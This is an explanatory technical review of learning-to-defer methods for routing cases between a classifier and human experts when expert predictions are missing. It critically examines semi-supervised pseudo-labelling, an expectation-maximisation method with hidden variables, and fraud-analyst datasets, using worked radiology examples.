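The weakness of FixMatch is that the predictor generates its own targets. If the radiologist would in fact have missed the pneumonia in the example, nothing in the second sum corrects the pseudo-label, and training makes the predictor more certain of it. Li, Xiong and Hoi (2020), in *CoMatch*, call this confirmation bias and try to reduce it by also consulting similar images:

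$$q = \alpha\, p + (1-\alpha)\sum_k a_k\, p_k$$

The pseudo-label $q$ combines the model's own output $p$ with a weighted average of its outputs $p_k$ for recently processed images, where the weights $a_k$ are larger for images with similar embeddings. If an image has a real label, that label is used in place of $p_k$. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight on $p$, to 0.9 for CIFAR-10. With that setting, if the predictor gives the X-ray 97% and the weighted average of its neighbours is 60%, the combined value is 0.873 + 0.06, or 93.3%. This is below the threshold, so the X-ray is excluded for now. CoMatch also keeps the pseudo-label as a probability instead of rounding it to 0 or 1.

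A further loss term trains a second, smaller embedding in which images with similar pseudo-labels lie close together. This term is cruder with two outcomes than with ten classes, because if the expert is usually right, most pairs of images share the pseudo-label "correct" and the term pulls nearly all of them together.

One step in the original CoMatch would distort predictions of expert correctness. To stop the model from favouring a few classes, Li and colleagues divide each output by the model's recent average output and rescale the result. If an expert is right on 90% of cases, the average output would be about 90% "correct", so an X-ray with exactly this probability would be rescaled to 50%. The step makes sense for a dataset with equally common classes, but a developer who trains on expert correctness should drop it or adapt it to the expert's accuracy.

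### The smoothness assumption

The approach relies on the smoothness assumption, that an expert who errs on one case also errs on cases with similar embeddings. If this were false, a dozen readings would not help predict whether the expert would be correct on the thousands of unread images.

The embedding comes from training on ground-truth labels, so it separates sick from healthy patients, but not necessarily easy from hard cases. If support devices are equally common among sick and healthy patients, they don't help to identify pneumonia, and the embedding may barely encode them. The expertise predictor would then fail to predict that Mozannar and Sontag's simulated radiologist is more accurate on X-rays with a device, however many of the radiologist's readings it had. Real radiologists' accuracy also varies within a class. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated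 Image Labels* (Steiner and Shetty, 2019) reports that the same radiologists detected about 79% of collapsed lungs in one collection of X-rays but only 52% in another, and suggests that the second collection contained harder cases. An embedding is useful for deferral to the extent that it captures this kind of difficulty.

The assumption is also least reliable on images the network misclassifies, where deferring to the radiologist could prevent an error. When the network mistakes a pneumonia X-ray for a healthy one, the X-ray's embedding probably lies among those of healthy patients, so the predictor estimates the radiologist's correctness from how well she reads healthy patients' X-rays. Li and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier semi-supervised methods, which compared images by features so close to the class predictions that both were likely to contain the same errors.

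FixMatch also assumes that changing an image's contrast or sharpness does not change its label. This assumption suits class labels better than expert correctness. Poor contrast does not change whether a photograph shows a cat, but it may well cause a radiologist to misread an X-ray. Training the predictor to give the same output at every level of contrast and sharpness could therefore prevent it from learning a real pattern in the radiologist's errors.

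### What the artificial predictions leave out

Step 3 turns a probability into a yes or no. Suppose the radiologist is right on 70% of a group of similar X-rays and the classifier on 80%, so the system should classify them itself. A predictor that estimated her accuracy perfectly would output 0.7 for each X-ray. Step 3 would record "correct" every time, making her artificial accuracy on the group 100%. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the share for deferral would become 0.50 and the share for the most likely class 0.40. The system would defer the whole group, and its error rate would rise from 20% to 30%.

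The developer has two simple remedies. In Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the developer can replace the indicator with the estimated probability, which restores the right shares of 0.41 and 0.47. For other algorithms, the developer can draw each artificial prediction at random, with a probability of 0.7 that it is correct. Both remedies need reliable probabilities, though, and training on pseudo-labels pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Checking the probabilities would require more expert predictions.

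Choosing the wrong class at random also removes the expert's tendency to confuse particular classes from the data. Suppose the radiologist misreads 20 of 100 pneumonia X-rays and calls all 20 fluid in the lungs. Even if the expertise predictor finds every error, the artificial record will show about ten answers of "fluid" and ten of "healthy".

Mozannar and Sontag's loss is unaffected because it uses only whether the expert was correct. The invented answers do distort the results of methods that use the expert's actual answers. Bary and colleagues' segregativity, for example, leaves out cases where the expert's answer lies outside the set of plausible classes. For the set {pneumonia, fluid}, this radiologist's real accuracy on pneumonia X-rays is 80 out of 100. In the artificial record it is 80 out of 90, or 89%, because the ten invented answers of "healthy" fall outside the set. The confusion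 matrices of Kerrigan and colleagues would be wrong in the same way. The problem does not arise in tasks with only two classes, since there is only one wrong answer.

### Synthetic experts on CIFAR-100

Hemmer and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small photographs in 100 subclasses, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The task was to name each photograph's superclass, with 40,000 images for training. The synthetic expert H60 is always right on 60 of the subclasses, and H90 is always right on 90. On the others, the expert picks a subclass at random, favouring similar ones.

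The number of expert predictions ranged from 40 to 5,000, with equal numbers per superclass. Forty labels are two per superclass, which leaves on average about 64 of the 100 subclasses with no label. The predictor can estimate the expert's correctness on those subclasses only from their resemblance to labelled ones. This is easier in the experiment than it might be in practice, because Hemmer and colleagues made each expert good at subclasses with similar EfficientNet-B1 features. Their embedding model has the same architecture, so the smoothness assumption holds largely by construction.

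They scored the expertise predictor by $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and gives more weight to precision:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The main text does not state whether "correct" or "incorrect" is the positive outcome, but the scores suggest it is "correct". Every method scores higher for H90 than for H60 at every number of labels. If errors were the positive outcome, scores would probably be lower for H90, because a sample of 40 labels contains only about four of its errors. If "correct" is the positive outcome, precision is the share of the predictor's "correct" outputs for which the expert was correct, and recall is the share of the expert's correct answers that the predictor identifies.

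This choice has an awkward consequence. A predictor that ignores the image and always outputs "correct" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the expert's accuracy $p$, so it scores

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,p}{1+0.25\,p}$$

This floor is 65.2% for an accuracy of 60% and 91.8% for an accuracy of 90%. Hemmer and colleagues did not report it, but the table compares it with their results. The rows marked "raw images" show semi-supervised learning without the embedding from step 1. The one-layer network and the support vector classifier use the embedding but are trained only on the images with expert predictions.

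| $F_{0.5}$ in % | H60: 40 labels | 120 | 5,000 | H90: 40 labels | 120 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| FixMatch, raw images | 68.8 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 91.4 | 95.8 |
| CoMatch, raw images | 75.0 | 79.2 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| Embedding, one-layer network | 75.7 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Embedding, support vectors | 74.5 | 81.6 | 89.2 | 92.1 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
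| Embedding with FixMatch | 79.7 | 84.1 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| Embedding with CoMatch | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

For H60, the full method clearly learns something from 40 labels, since it scores more than 14 points above the floor. For H90, with up to 120 labels, FixMatch and CoMatch on raw images do worse than a predictor that ignores the images, and the embedding with FixMatch is barely above the floor at 40 labels. The true floor is also somewhat higher, because a random guess is sometimes the right superclass. If one guess in five were right, H90 would be correct on 92% of images and the floor would be 93.5%.

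High scores near such a floor are hard to interpret. Suppose an expert misreads 100 of 1,000 images. A predictor that catches 50 of these errors but raises 30 false alarms scores 95.0%, only three points more than one that catches none. H90's score of about 95% at 120 labels could therefore mean that the predictor finds roughly half of the errors. The share of errors found would be more informative, because deferral depends on it.

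The comparison also shows how much the embedding and the unread images each contribute. For H60 with fewer than 1,000 labels, adding the embedding raises the average score of FixMatch by 8.8 points and that of CoMatch by 3.5. The unread images add about four points, measured as the difference between the full method and the one-layer network, whose predictor has the same form. For H90, the embedding adds three to four points and the unread images about two.

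For H60, the choice of semi-supervised method hardly matters once the developer uses the embedding. CoMatch beats FixMatch by more than five points on raw images but by almost nothing on embeddings, probably because its main advantage comes from comparing similar images, which the embedding already groups together. For H90 with 40 labels, CoMatch still does better on embeddings.

With 1,000 labels or more, the full method still beats the one-layer network but no longer clearly beats the support vector classifier, which also does not use the unread images. At 5,000 labels, the support vector classifier scores two points higher than the full method for H60, and CoMatch on raw images scores best for H90 by a small margin. CoMatch may do best there because 5,000 expert predictions are enough to learn features that suit the expert better than an embedding designed for the ground-truth labels.

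### A real radiologist

The second experiment used chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, with readings by real radiologists. Hemmer and colleagues chose the radiologist who had read the most images (2,350) and studied one finding, airspace opacity, which is a hazy white area where something other than air fills part of the lung. They set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, which leaves roughly 1,900 training images, and used between 4 and 500 of the radiologist's readings.

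| $F_{0.5}$ in % | 4 labels | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, raw images | 57.0 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 56.4 | 83.4 | 87.3 |
| CoMatch, raw images | 70.9 | 69.2 | 76.8 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 84.5 | 89.8 |
| Embedding, one-layer network | 85.9 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| Embedding, support vectors | 59.9 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
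| Embedding with FixMatch | 90.7 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Embedding with CoMatch | 88.6 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 |

With fewer than 100 labels, the embedding raises the average score of FixMatch by about 30 points and that of CoMatch by about 20. The unlabelled images add only two to three points over the one-layer network, and with 100 labels or more they give no consistent gain.

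The scores of the full method, the embedding with FixMatch, stay within a range of about one point between 8 labels and 500, although the expert's work increases more than sixtyfold. Hemmer and colleagues take the high scores at small numbers of labels as evidence that the method learns an individual's capabilities from very few readings. But a predictor that had learned only that this radiologist is usually right would also produce high scores that barely change with more labels.

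Knowing the radiologist's accuracy would settle which explanation is right, but the main text does not give it. If it were 91%, a predictor that always outputs "correct" would score 92.7%, matching the best result in the table. *Who Should Predict?* provides indirect evidence from a test on airspace opacity in the same dataset, with a randomly chosen reader for each image. Two of the seven deferral methods reached exactly the same system accuracy, 89.4%, which would happen if both deferred every image. In that case, 89.4% would be the readers' average accuracy. If so, and if Hemmer and colleagues' radiologist is typical, always predicting "correct" would score about 91.3%, at most 1.4 points below the full method.

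It is also doubtful that the predictor learned much about the radiologist's errors. If she is right on 90% of the images, a random sample of twelve readings contains 1.2 errors on average, and there is a 28% chance that it contains none, which would leave the predictor with no basis for predicting where she will make one. With four readings, the chance of no errors is 66%.

Some of the errors may be unpredictable no matter how many labels are available. Radiologists often disagree about airspace opacity. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* measures agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

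In the dataset's 2026 paper, individual radiologists agreed with the majority at a kappa of 0.62 for overall verdicts but only 0.48 for airspace opacity, in line with earlier reports. If a radiologist's reading of a borderline image could go either way, her errors are partly chance, and the best yes-or-no prediction of whether she reads it correctly may still be "correct".

Google Cloud, which distributes the ground-truth labels, explains that three radiologists first read each image independently. Their answer became final if they agreed; otherwise they reviewed the image again for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. The radiologist in the experiment was therefore on the panel that judged her. Whenever all three agreed at the start, she was correct by definition, so her measured accuracy is probably higher than an independent panel would have found.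 The readers also knew only the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray, so the experiment leaves out the harder case of a radiologist who has the patient's records.

### Accuracy of the finished systems

Hemmer and colleagues then trained three deferral algorithms on the real and artificial predictions. The first was Mozannar and Sontag's joint method. The second, by Raghu and colleagues, trains a classifier and a model of human error separately and compares their confidence. The third, by Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, assigns each image to either the classifier or the expert, whichever has the lower loss on it, and trains the classifier only on the images assigned to it.

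With six expert predictions per class (120 on CIFAR-100 and 12 on the X-rays), the systems came close to the accuracy they reach with a complete set of expert predictions. Mozannar and Sontag's method kept 99.0% of that accuracy for H60, 98.8% for H90 and 99.1% for the radiologist. The other two algorithms kept 98.8% on the X-rays. These percentages are shares of total accuracy, a more lenient measure than the share of the gain from deferral.

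In both experiments, the systems with the full method were more accurate than the expert alone and the classifier alone at every number of labels. This is some evidence that the X-ray predictor did not always output "correct". If it had, the surrogate loss would have favoured deferring nearly every image, and the system would have been about as accurate as the radiologist. The evidence is not conclusive, because the loss is the same whether the system defers or not on images where the classifier is certain, so a trained network might still have classified many of those images itself.

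System accuracy is also an insensitive measure of the expertise predictor's quality. On the X-rays with fewer than 100 labels, leaving out the embedding lowered the average $F_{0.5}$ score by about 25 points, yet the full method's advantage in system accuracy was only 1.7% to 2.4%, depending on the algorithm. If the radiologist and the classifier are each right on nine images out of ten, both are right on at least eight, and it makes no difference which of them answers those. Adding the unread images improved system accuracy even less, by 0.06% to 2.1% on average compared with predictors that use the embedding alone. A developer who wants a simple system could therefore omit the semi-supervised part and lose little system accuracy.

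Artificial predictions could also make a system less fair, for instance if the predictor overestimates the radiologist's accuracy on a group of patients whose images she reads poorly. Hemmer and colleagues measured the gap in system accuracy between men and women, and the average deviation of five age groups' accuracy from the overall accuracy. They compared both measures with those of the same systems trained on complete expert predictions. The table gives the change in each measure in percentage points, averaged over all numbers of labels.

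| Deferral algorithm | Change in gender gap | Change in age deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | −0.72 | +2.63 |
| Raghu and colleagues | −1.53 | +1.74 |
| Okati and colleagues | +0.29 | +0.80 |

They conclude that the artificial predictions do not systematically amplify bias. The gender results support this, since the changes are small and go in both directions. For age, the disparity grew with all three algorithms. These increases could still be chance, because five equal age groups would have fewer than a hundred test images each, making each group's accuracy uncertain by about six points in either direction. The three results are also not independent, since the algorithms share the same radiologist and test images. But a shortage of expert predictions is also a plausible cause, since twelve predictions amount to two or three per age group, too few to show that a radiologist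 does worse on older patients.

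## Treating missing expert predictions as hidden variables

Hemmer and colleagues' method fills in readings that the radiologist never made, and the deferral algorithm then gives them the same weight as real ones. Nguyen and colleagues object that this two-phase design can amplify errors. If the first phase wrongly predicts that the radiologist reads a certain group of X-rays well, the second phase treats that prediction as data and sends her those X-rays, with no way to correct the mistake.

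Probabilistic learning to defer treats each missing expert prediction as a hidden variable instead of filling in an artificial prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the variable's possible values and re-estimates them throughout training. The method is designed for several experts who have each labelled a different part of the data.

### The mixture model

The system consists of $J$ human experts and a classifier. For an X-ray $x$, the deferral rule gives each of these $J+1$ members a probability $\pi_j(x)$ of handling the case. A separate network for each expert, called the expert model, estimates the probability $f_j(k \mid x)$ that the expert would answer class $k$.

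The model assumes that the training data arise as follows. Every expert answers, the deferral rule picks one member $z$, and the ground-truth label $y$ is then drawn from that member's answer:

$$P(y, m_1,\dots,m_J, z \mid x) \;=\; \pi_z(x)\; P(y \mid m_z)\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} f_j(m_j \mid x)$$

Real labels aren't produced this way, but the assumption is useful for training. The recorded labels are probable under this model only if the deferral rule favours members who answer correctly, so making the labels more probable improves the rule. For an expert, $P(y \mid m_z)$ should strictly be 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, but Nguyen and colleagues smooth these values slightly because the logarithm of 0 is infinite. For the classifier, $P(y \mid m_z)$ is the probability it gives to the true class.

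The picked member $z$ is always hidden, because no dataset records who should have handled a case. The missing expert predictions are hidden too. Training uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm to maximise the probability of the labels and the available expert predictions. This standard method alternates between estimating the hidden variables (the E-step) and updating the networks (the M-step).

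### The two steps

The E-step keeps the networks fixed and computes a probability distribution $q$ for each hidden variable:

$$q(z=j) \;\propto\; \pi_j(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(m_j)}\big[\ln P(y\mid m_j)\big]\Big)$$

$$q(m_j=k) \;\propto\; f_j(k\mid x)\; P(y\mid m_j=k)^{\,q(z=j)}$$

In the first formula, a member's probability of being the right choice increases with the deferral rule's current preference for that member and with how well the member's answer fits the label. This fit is measured by an expected logarithm, which equals the logarithm for the expert's actual answer when that prediction is available. The second formula applies only to missing predictions. It starts from the expert model's estimate and shifts it towards the ground-truth label, with a larger shift when this expert is more likely to be the right choice. Each formula uses the other's result, so the algorithm repeats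 both ten times.

The M-step keeps $q$ fixed and updates the networks to maximise, summed over all training examples,

$$\sum_{z} q(z)\ln \pi_z(x) \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{available}} \ln f_j(m_j\mid x) \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{missing}}\sum_k q(m_j=k)\,\ln f_j(k\mid x)$$

The first term trains the deferral rule to predict the right member from the image. The second trains the expert models on real answers, and the third trains them on estimated answers. The classifier learns from the ground-truth labels. An optional workload constraint adjusts $q(z)$ between the two steps so that each member receives a chosen share of the cases.

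### One X-ray with a missing reading

Suppose a panel has labelled an X-ray as pneumonia. Radiologist A answered "fluid", and radiologist B has not read the X-ray. B's expert model assigns 60% to pneumonia, 30% to fluid and 10% to healthy, and the classifier assigns 50% to pneumonia. The smoothed match is 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.05 for each wrong one.

In the first pass, A's weight is 0.40 × 0.05, or 0.02, because her answer was wrong. B's expected log match is 0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.05, which corresponds to a match of 0.28 and a weight of about 0.08. The classifier's weight is 0.30 × 0.50, or 0.15. Dividing by the sum gives A 8%, B 33% and the classifier 59%. The second formula then raises the probability that B would have answered "pneumonia" from 60% to 80%, which in turn increases B's weight in the next pass. After ten passes the values have settled:

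| | Deferral rule before | Match with the label | Probability of being the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Radiologist B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 52% |
| Classifier | 0.30 | 0.50 | 42% |

The estimate for B's missing answer is now 87% pneumonia, 10% fluid and 3% healthy. The M-step moves the deferral rule's probabilities towards those in the last column. It also trains A's expert model on her real answer, "fluid", and B's on the three estimated percentages.

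A two-phase method would have recorded "pneumonia" as B's answer, giving B a 61% probability of being the right choice. This is not far from 52%, but fragile. If B's model had given 45% for pneumonia and 50% for fluid, the two-phase method would have recorded "fluid", and B's probability would have dropped to 8%. With a hidden variable, it would have dropped only to 43%.

The hidden-variable method has its own bias, because the second formula can shift a missing prediction only towards the ground truth. This shift is justified if the prediction of B's model is uncertain because the image is ambiguous, since the label then helps to determine what a competent radiologist would have said, but not if it is uncertain because B often misreads such images. Suppose B is right on 60% of similar pneumonia X-rays and has read 30% of them. If her probability of being the right choice stays at 52%, repeated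 rounds raise the expert model's estimate of her accuracy to about 85%. The method can therefore overestimate an expert's accuracy on images she has not read, even though it does not treat guesses as facts.

### Results at missing rates from 0.2 to 0.7

Nguyen and colleagues removed expert predictions at random from four datasets:

- **CIFAR-100:** two synthetic experts sort photographs into 20 superclasses. Each is always right on ten superclasses and wrong half of the time on the other ten.
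- **NIH:** the radiologist from Hemmer and colleagues' experiment judges chest X-rays for airspace opacity.
- **Chaoyang:** three pathologists sort images of colon tissue into four categories, with accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%. Most of the tests leave out the third pathologist.
- **MiceBone:** eight annotators sort microscope images of mouse bone into three classes, with accuracies of roughly 80% to 87%.

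The score is the area under the coverage-accuracy curve, multiplied by 100. It equals the system's average accuracy in percent over all levels of coverage, from the experts answering everything to the classifier answering everything. The workload constraint sets the coverage.

The naive baseline restricts the deferral rule to members whose answer is available for the image. The two semi-supervised baselines fill in the missing predictions with FixMatch or with MixMatch, a similar earlier method, and then train a standard deferral system. When no predictions are missing, all four methods are the same algorithm, which scores 75.38 on CIFAR-100, 89.49 on Chaoyang with two experts and 79.58 on MiceBone.

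| Dataset | Experts | Missing rate | Hidden variables | Naive | FixMatch | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 0.3 | 73.33 | 72.80 | 67.39 | 66.95 |
| | | 0.5 | 72.13 | 70.83 | 67.27 | 66.80 |
| | | 0.7 | 71.19 | 67.68 | 66.52 | 65.52 |
| NIH | 1 | 0.2 | 93.40 | 91.79 | 91.41 | 92.26 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 0.3 | 90.50 | 87.48 | 86.86 | 86.90 |
| | | 0.5 | 90.03 | 87.46 | 86.66 | 88.12 |
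| | | 0.7 | 88.41 | 87.09 | 86.92 | 87.11 |
| Chaoyang | 3 | 0.5 | 91.07 | 89.94 | 90.33 | 88.55 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 0.3 | 83.48 | 79.67 | 81.87 | 81.02 |
| | | 0.5 | 83.69 | 80.30 | 82.12 | 82.19 |
| | | 0.7 | 83.10 | 81.31 | 82.55 | 80.60 |

The hidden-variable method has the highest score in every setting with missing predictions. Its advantage is clearest on CIFAR-100, where its lead over the naive baseline grows from 0.5 points when 30% of expert predictions are missing to 3.5 points when 70% are missing. At 70%, its score is 4.2 points lower than with complete predictions, while the naive baseline's is 7.7 points lower.

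The method's leads on the medical datasets are less certain, partly because the table gives only one score per setting and no measure of random variation. Batch size can also affect the results considerably. The method applies the workload constraint to small batches of images, and in a further test on Chaoyang at a missing rate of 0.3, reducing the batch from 100 images to 20 lowered its score from 90.50 to 87.60, almost exactly the naive baseline's score.

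The NIH result is weak evidence about how well the methods handle missing predictions. Nguyen and colleagues put the radiologist's accuracy at 99%, so her readings of the roughly 1,900 training images would contain only about 19 errors, and the differences between the methods probably depend more on the classifier's mistakes than on hers. The 99% is also hard to reconcile with Hemmer and colleagues' results for the same radiologist. If it held for Hemmer and colleagues' test images and "correct" was the positive outcome, a predictor that always outputs "correct" would have an $F_{0.5}$ score of 99.2%, yet their best score was 92.7%. The two papers may have processed the readings differently.

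### Why filling in predictions did harm on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the semi-supervised baselines, which fill in missing expert predictions, score lower at every missing rate than the naive baseline, which does without them. FixMatch with 30% of the predictions missing (67.39) even scores slightly below the naive baseline with 70% missing (67.68).

Nguyen and colleagues explain that their synthetic experts violate the smoothness assumption because the experts' errors are random flips between two classes. If an expert labels half of the fish correctly and half as flowers, two nearly identical fish can have different expert predictions, and nothing in the images explains the difference.

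A network trained on these answers can at best learn that "fish" and "flowers" are equally likely. When it must fill in one answer, a slight imbalance in the sample may make it choose the same one for nearly every fish the expert hasn't labeled. With 70% of the predictions missing, an expert whose true accuracy on fish is 50% would then appear to be either about 85% or about 15% accurate. The deferral rule would learn to send the expert almost all fish or almost none.

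The expert's average accuracy on fish is still easy to learn from a sample, but predicting individual answers fails. A method that keeps the probabilities, such as the hidden-variable method, therefore loses much less. Drawing each artificial prediction at random according to its probability would probably also have helped the baselines.

By contrast, the assumption largely held for Hemmer and colleagues' synthetic experts because of how those experts were designed. Each paper therefore tested its method on synthetic experts that suited that method. Real experts probably fall somewhere in between, making some errors that depend on the image and some that don't.

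The comparison also doesn't test Hemmer and colleagues' full method, although Nguyen and colleagues cite that work as the source of the baselines. They describe one semi-supervised classifier per expert, which predicts the expert's answer. Neither the main text nor the appendix mentions an embedding trained on ground-truth labels, or the simpler target of whether the expert is correct. The baselines therefore resemble the weaker "raw images" versions in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments, but with a harder target of 20 classes instead of two. In those experiments, adding the embedding to FixMatch raised the $F_{0.5}$ score for the weaker expert by about four points even with 5,000 labels.

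FixMatch was also at a disadvantage on the medical datasets. According to the appendix, FixMatch's strong distortions suit ordinary photographs but can create artefacts in medical images, and other researchers often leave out some of these distortions. Nguyen and colleagues kept the original version for consistency with earlier work.

The results support one form of the objection to two-phase methods, namely that a hard artificial prediction can do harm when the expert's errors are random. They don't show that two-phase training is harmful in general. Testing that would require comparing the hidden-variable method with a two-phase method that uses the embedding and keeps its probabilities.

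### Why scores can rise when predictions are missing

On MiceBone, the naive baseline improves from 79.58 with complete predictions to 81.31 with 70% of them missing. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between the training and test images. With complete predictions, annotator 534 has the highest training accuracy, at 86.59%, and annotator 966 is only 0.05 percentage points behind, or about three images. On the test images, however, annotator 966 is right 87.56% of the time and annotator 534 only 84.45%.

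A deferral rule that sends most cases to the annotator with the best training record overfits to tiny differences between annotators. Removing predictions changes their ranking. At a missing rate of 0.7, annotator 290 ranks first and happens to be more accurate on the test images (85.29%) than annotator 534.

This change of annotator can explain only part of the improvement. It gains 0.8 points on deferred cases, and the system defers half of its cases when averaged over all levels of coverage, so the change accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.7 points. Missing predictions probably also help by preventing the rule from relying on a single annotator. A separate experiment at a missing rate of 0.3 supports this, since dividing the deferred cases evenly among the eight annotators gave better results than leaving the division free.

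The score with complete predictions is therefore not an upper limit on this dataset, nor on Chaoyang, where the hidden-variable method scores a point higher with 30% of the predictions missing than with none missing. Only the CIFAR-100 results meaningfully measure how much missing predictions reduce accuracy.

### How much data the method needs

At missing rates of 0.2 to 0.7, each expert has labelled 30% to 80% of the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, that is at least 15,000 predictions per expert. Hemmer and colleagues used at most a third as many, and their most important results are for 120, or 0.3% of their training images. On the NIH images, the hidden-variable method had about 1,500 of the radiologist's readings, while Hemmer and colleagues started with four.

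Nguyen and colleagues did not test budgets below 1%, and there are reasons to expect the method to do poorly there. Each expert model is a full image network with millions of weights to fit and no embedding to start from. The M-step also gives an estimated prediction as much total weight as a real one. If an expert had labelled 120 of 50,000 images, more than 99% of the terms in that expert model's training would come from the algorithm's own estimates. Nguyen and colleagues note that these terms resemble a standard semi-supervised technique that trains a model to be more confident about unlabelled cases. With few real predictions to correct it, the expert model could become confident in wrong predictions, as FixMatch can.

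The method suits a department where several experts have each labelled a substantial part of the collection, but a hospital with only a dozen readings from a new radiologist would need a different method.

The number of experts is also a limit because each expert needs a separate network. The table gives training times in hours on a GPU. The times for FixMatch include both phases.

| Dataset | Experts | Naive | FixMatch | Hidden variables |
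|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 5.1 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 4.4 | 29.7 | 12.8 |

The hidden-variable method is faster than the two-phase baselines, but it needs more time and memory for each additional expert. For hundreds of experts, Nguyen and colleagues suggest grouping experts who give similar answers and training one network per group. They also propose a single network that takes a description of the expert as an extra input.

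### One decision per case

Operational records often contain only one expert's decision per case. At a bank, for example, each fraud alert goes to a single analyst, who accepts or rejects the application. With nine analysts, each one's decisions are missing for 89% of cases. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) considers a related online setting, in which the system receives an expert's answer only if it pays for it. If the true outcome of every case becomes known, the classifier's errors can be measured on all cases, so only the experts' records have gaps.

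Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimate expert correctness from such records without filling in any predictions. Their system, DeCCaF, trains one expertise predictor for the whole team. The predictor takes the case $x$ and the identity $j$ of the analyst who decided it, and estimates the probability $p(x,j)$ that the decision was correct. Its loss for one record is

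$$\ell = -\mathbb{1}\{m_j = y\}\,\log p(x,j) \;-\; \mathbb{1}\{m_j \neq y\}\,\log\big(1-p(x,j)\big)$$

Each record contributes one term, so an analyst who did not see a case adds no term for it. The predictor can learn from the whole team which applications are difficult, and use each analyst's identity to learn how that analyst differs from the others. After training, it can estimate any analyst's chance of being correct on a new case. This approach is close to the single network that Nguyen and colleagues propose for large teams.

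DeCCaF's developers tested it on synthetic bank applications with nine synthetic analysts, whose errors depended on the details of the application. Each analyst decided about 2,900 randomly assigned alerts. The shared predictor ranked decisions by their chance of being correct slightly better on average than nine separate predictors did, but the margins of error overlapped. Its probabilities were more accurate in one cost setting and less accurate in another, so the benefit of pooling the records was modest.

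Both approaches ranked decisions worse than chance in the setting where a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a false alarm. In that setting, when the alert rate was low, missed frauds made up only about 0.3% of decisions, or roughly nine per analyst. Thousands of decisions can therefore still contain too few of the errors that matter. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer (2025)* also objects that the approach may require unrealistic amounts of annotation.

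The problem is worse in a larger team. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, created a dataset with fifty synthetic analysts and again one decision per training case. They trained a predictor on the application and the analyst's identity to estimate the chances of a false alarm and of a missed fraud. In all sixteen scenarios with the full team, random assignment cost less than assignment based on these estimates, perhaps because the training data contained too few fraud cases. In teams whose analysts followed simpler patterns, such as relying on fewer details of the application, the estimates did help when the system used them to assign a whole batch of cases at once.

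## Choosing which cases the expert labels

The methods described so far use cases the expert has already labelled, usually a random sample. A hospital that is still collecting readings can choose which X-rays the radiologist reads. Choosing well can save many readings, because once a few readings have revealed most of her error pattern, her answer on a random X-ray is usually predictable.

### Searching for one threshold

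Suppose a collection of X-rays has blur scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the radiologist reads an X-ray correctly if its score is below 0.85 and incorrectly otherwise. The hospital doesn't know this threshold, but can find it by bisection, each time asking the radiologist to read an X-ray whose score is in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be.

| Reading | Blur score | Radiologist's answer | The threshold lies between |
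|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | correct | 0.500 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.750 | correct | 0.750 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | wrong | 0.750 and 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.813 | correct | 0.813 and 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.844 | correct | 0.844 and 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.859 | wrong | 0.844 and 0.859 |
| 7 | 0.852 | wrong | 0.844 and 0.852 |

Each answer halves the range, so seven readings narrow it to 1/128, which is less than 0.01.

A random X-ray has a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 below the threshold. The chance that $n$ random X-rays all miss this strip is $0.99^n$, so the expert has to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of reading at least one inside it. For a 95% chance of at least one reading that close on each side of the threshold, the expert has to read about 370.

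Most random readings don't help locate the threshold. After fifty of them, the gap between the highest score with a correct reading and the lowest score with a wrong one averages about 0.04, so the next random X-ray has a 96% chance of falling outside the gap and adding nothing. Locating the threshold ten times more precisely takes three more readings with bisection and about 2,700 more with random sampling.

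### Querying where deferral rules disagree

Real cases differ in many respects, so they have no obvious middle. CAL, a standard active learning algorithm from 1994, instead keeps every candidate model that fits the answers so far and selects only cases on which at least two of these candidates disagree. In the blur example, the candidates are possible thresholds, and they disagree on the range in the last column of the table. CAL picks a random case from this range rather than the middle one, so it needs about ten readings on average instead of seven.

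Charusaie and colleagues developed two versions of CAL for deferral. Both assume that ground-truth labels are plentiful and that some available pair of classifier and deferral rule makes no errors.

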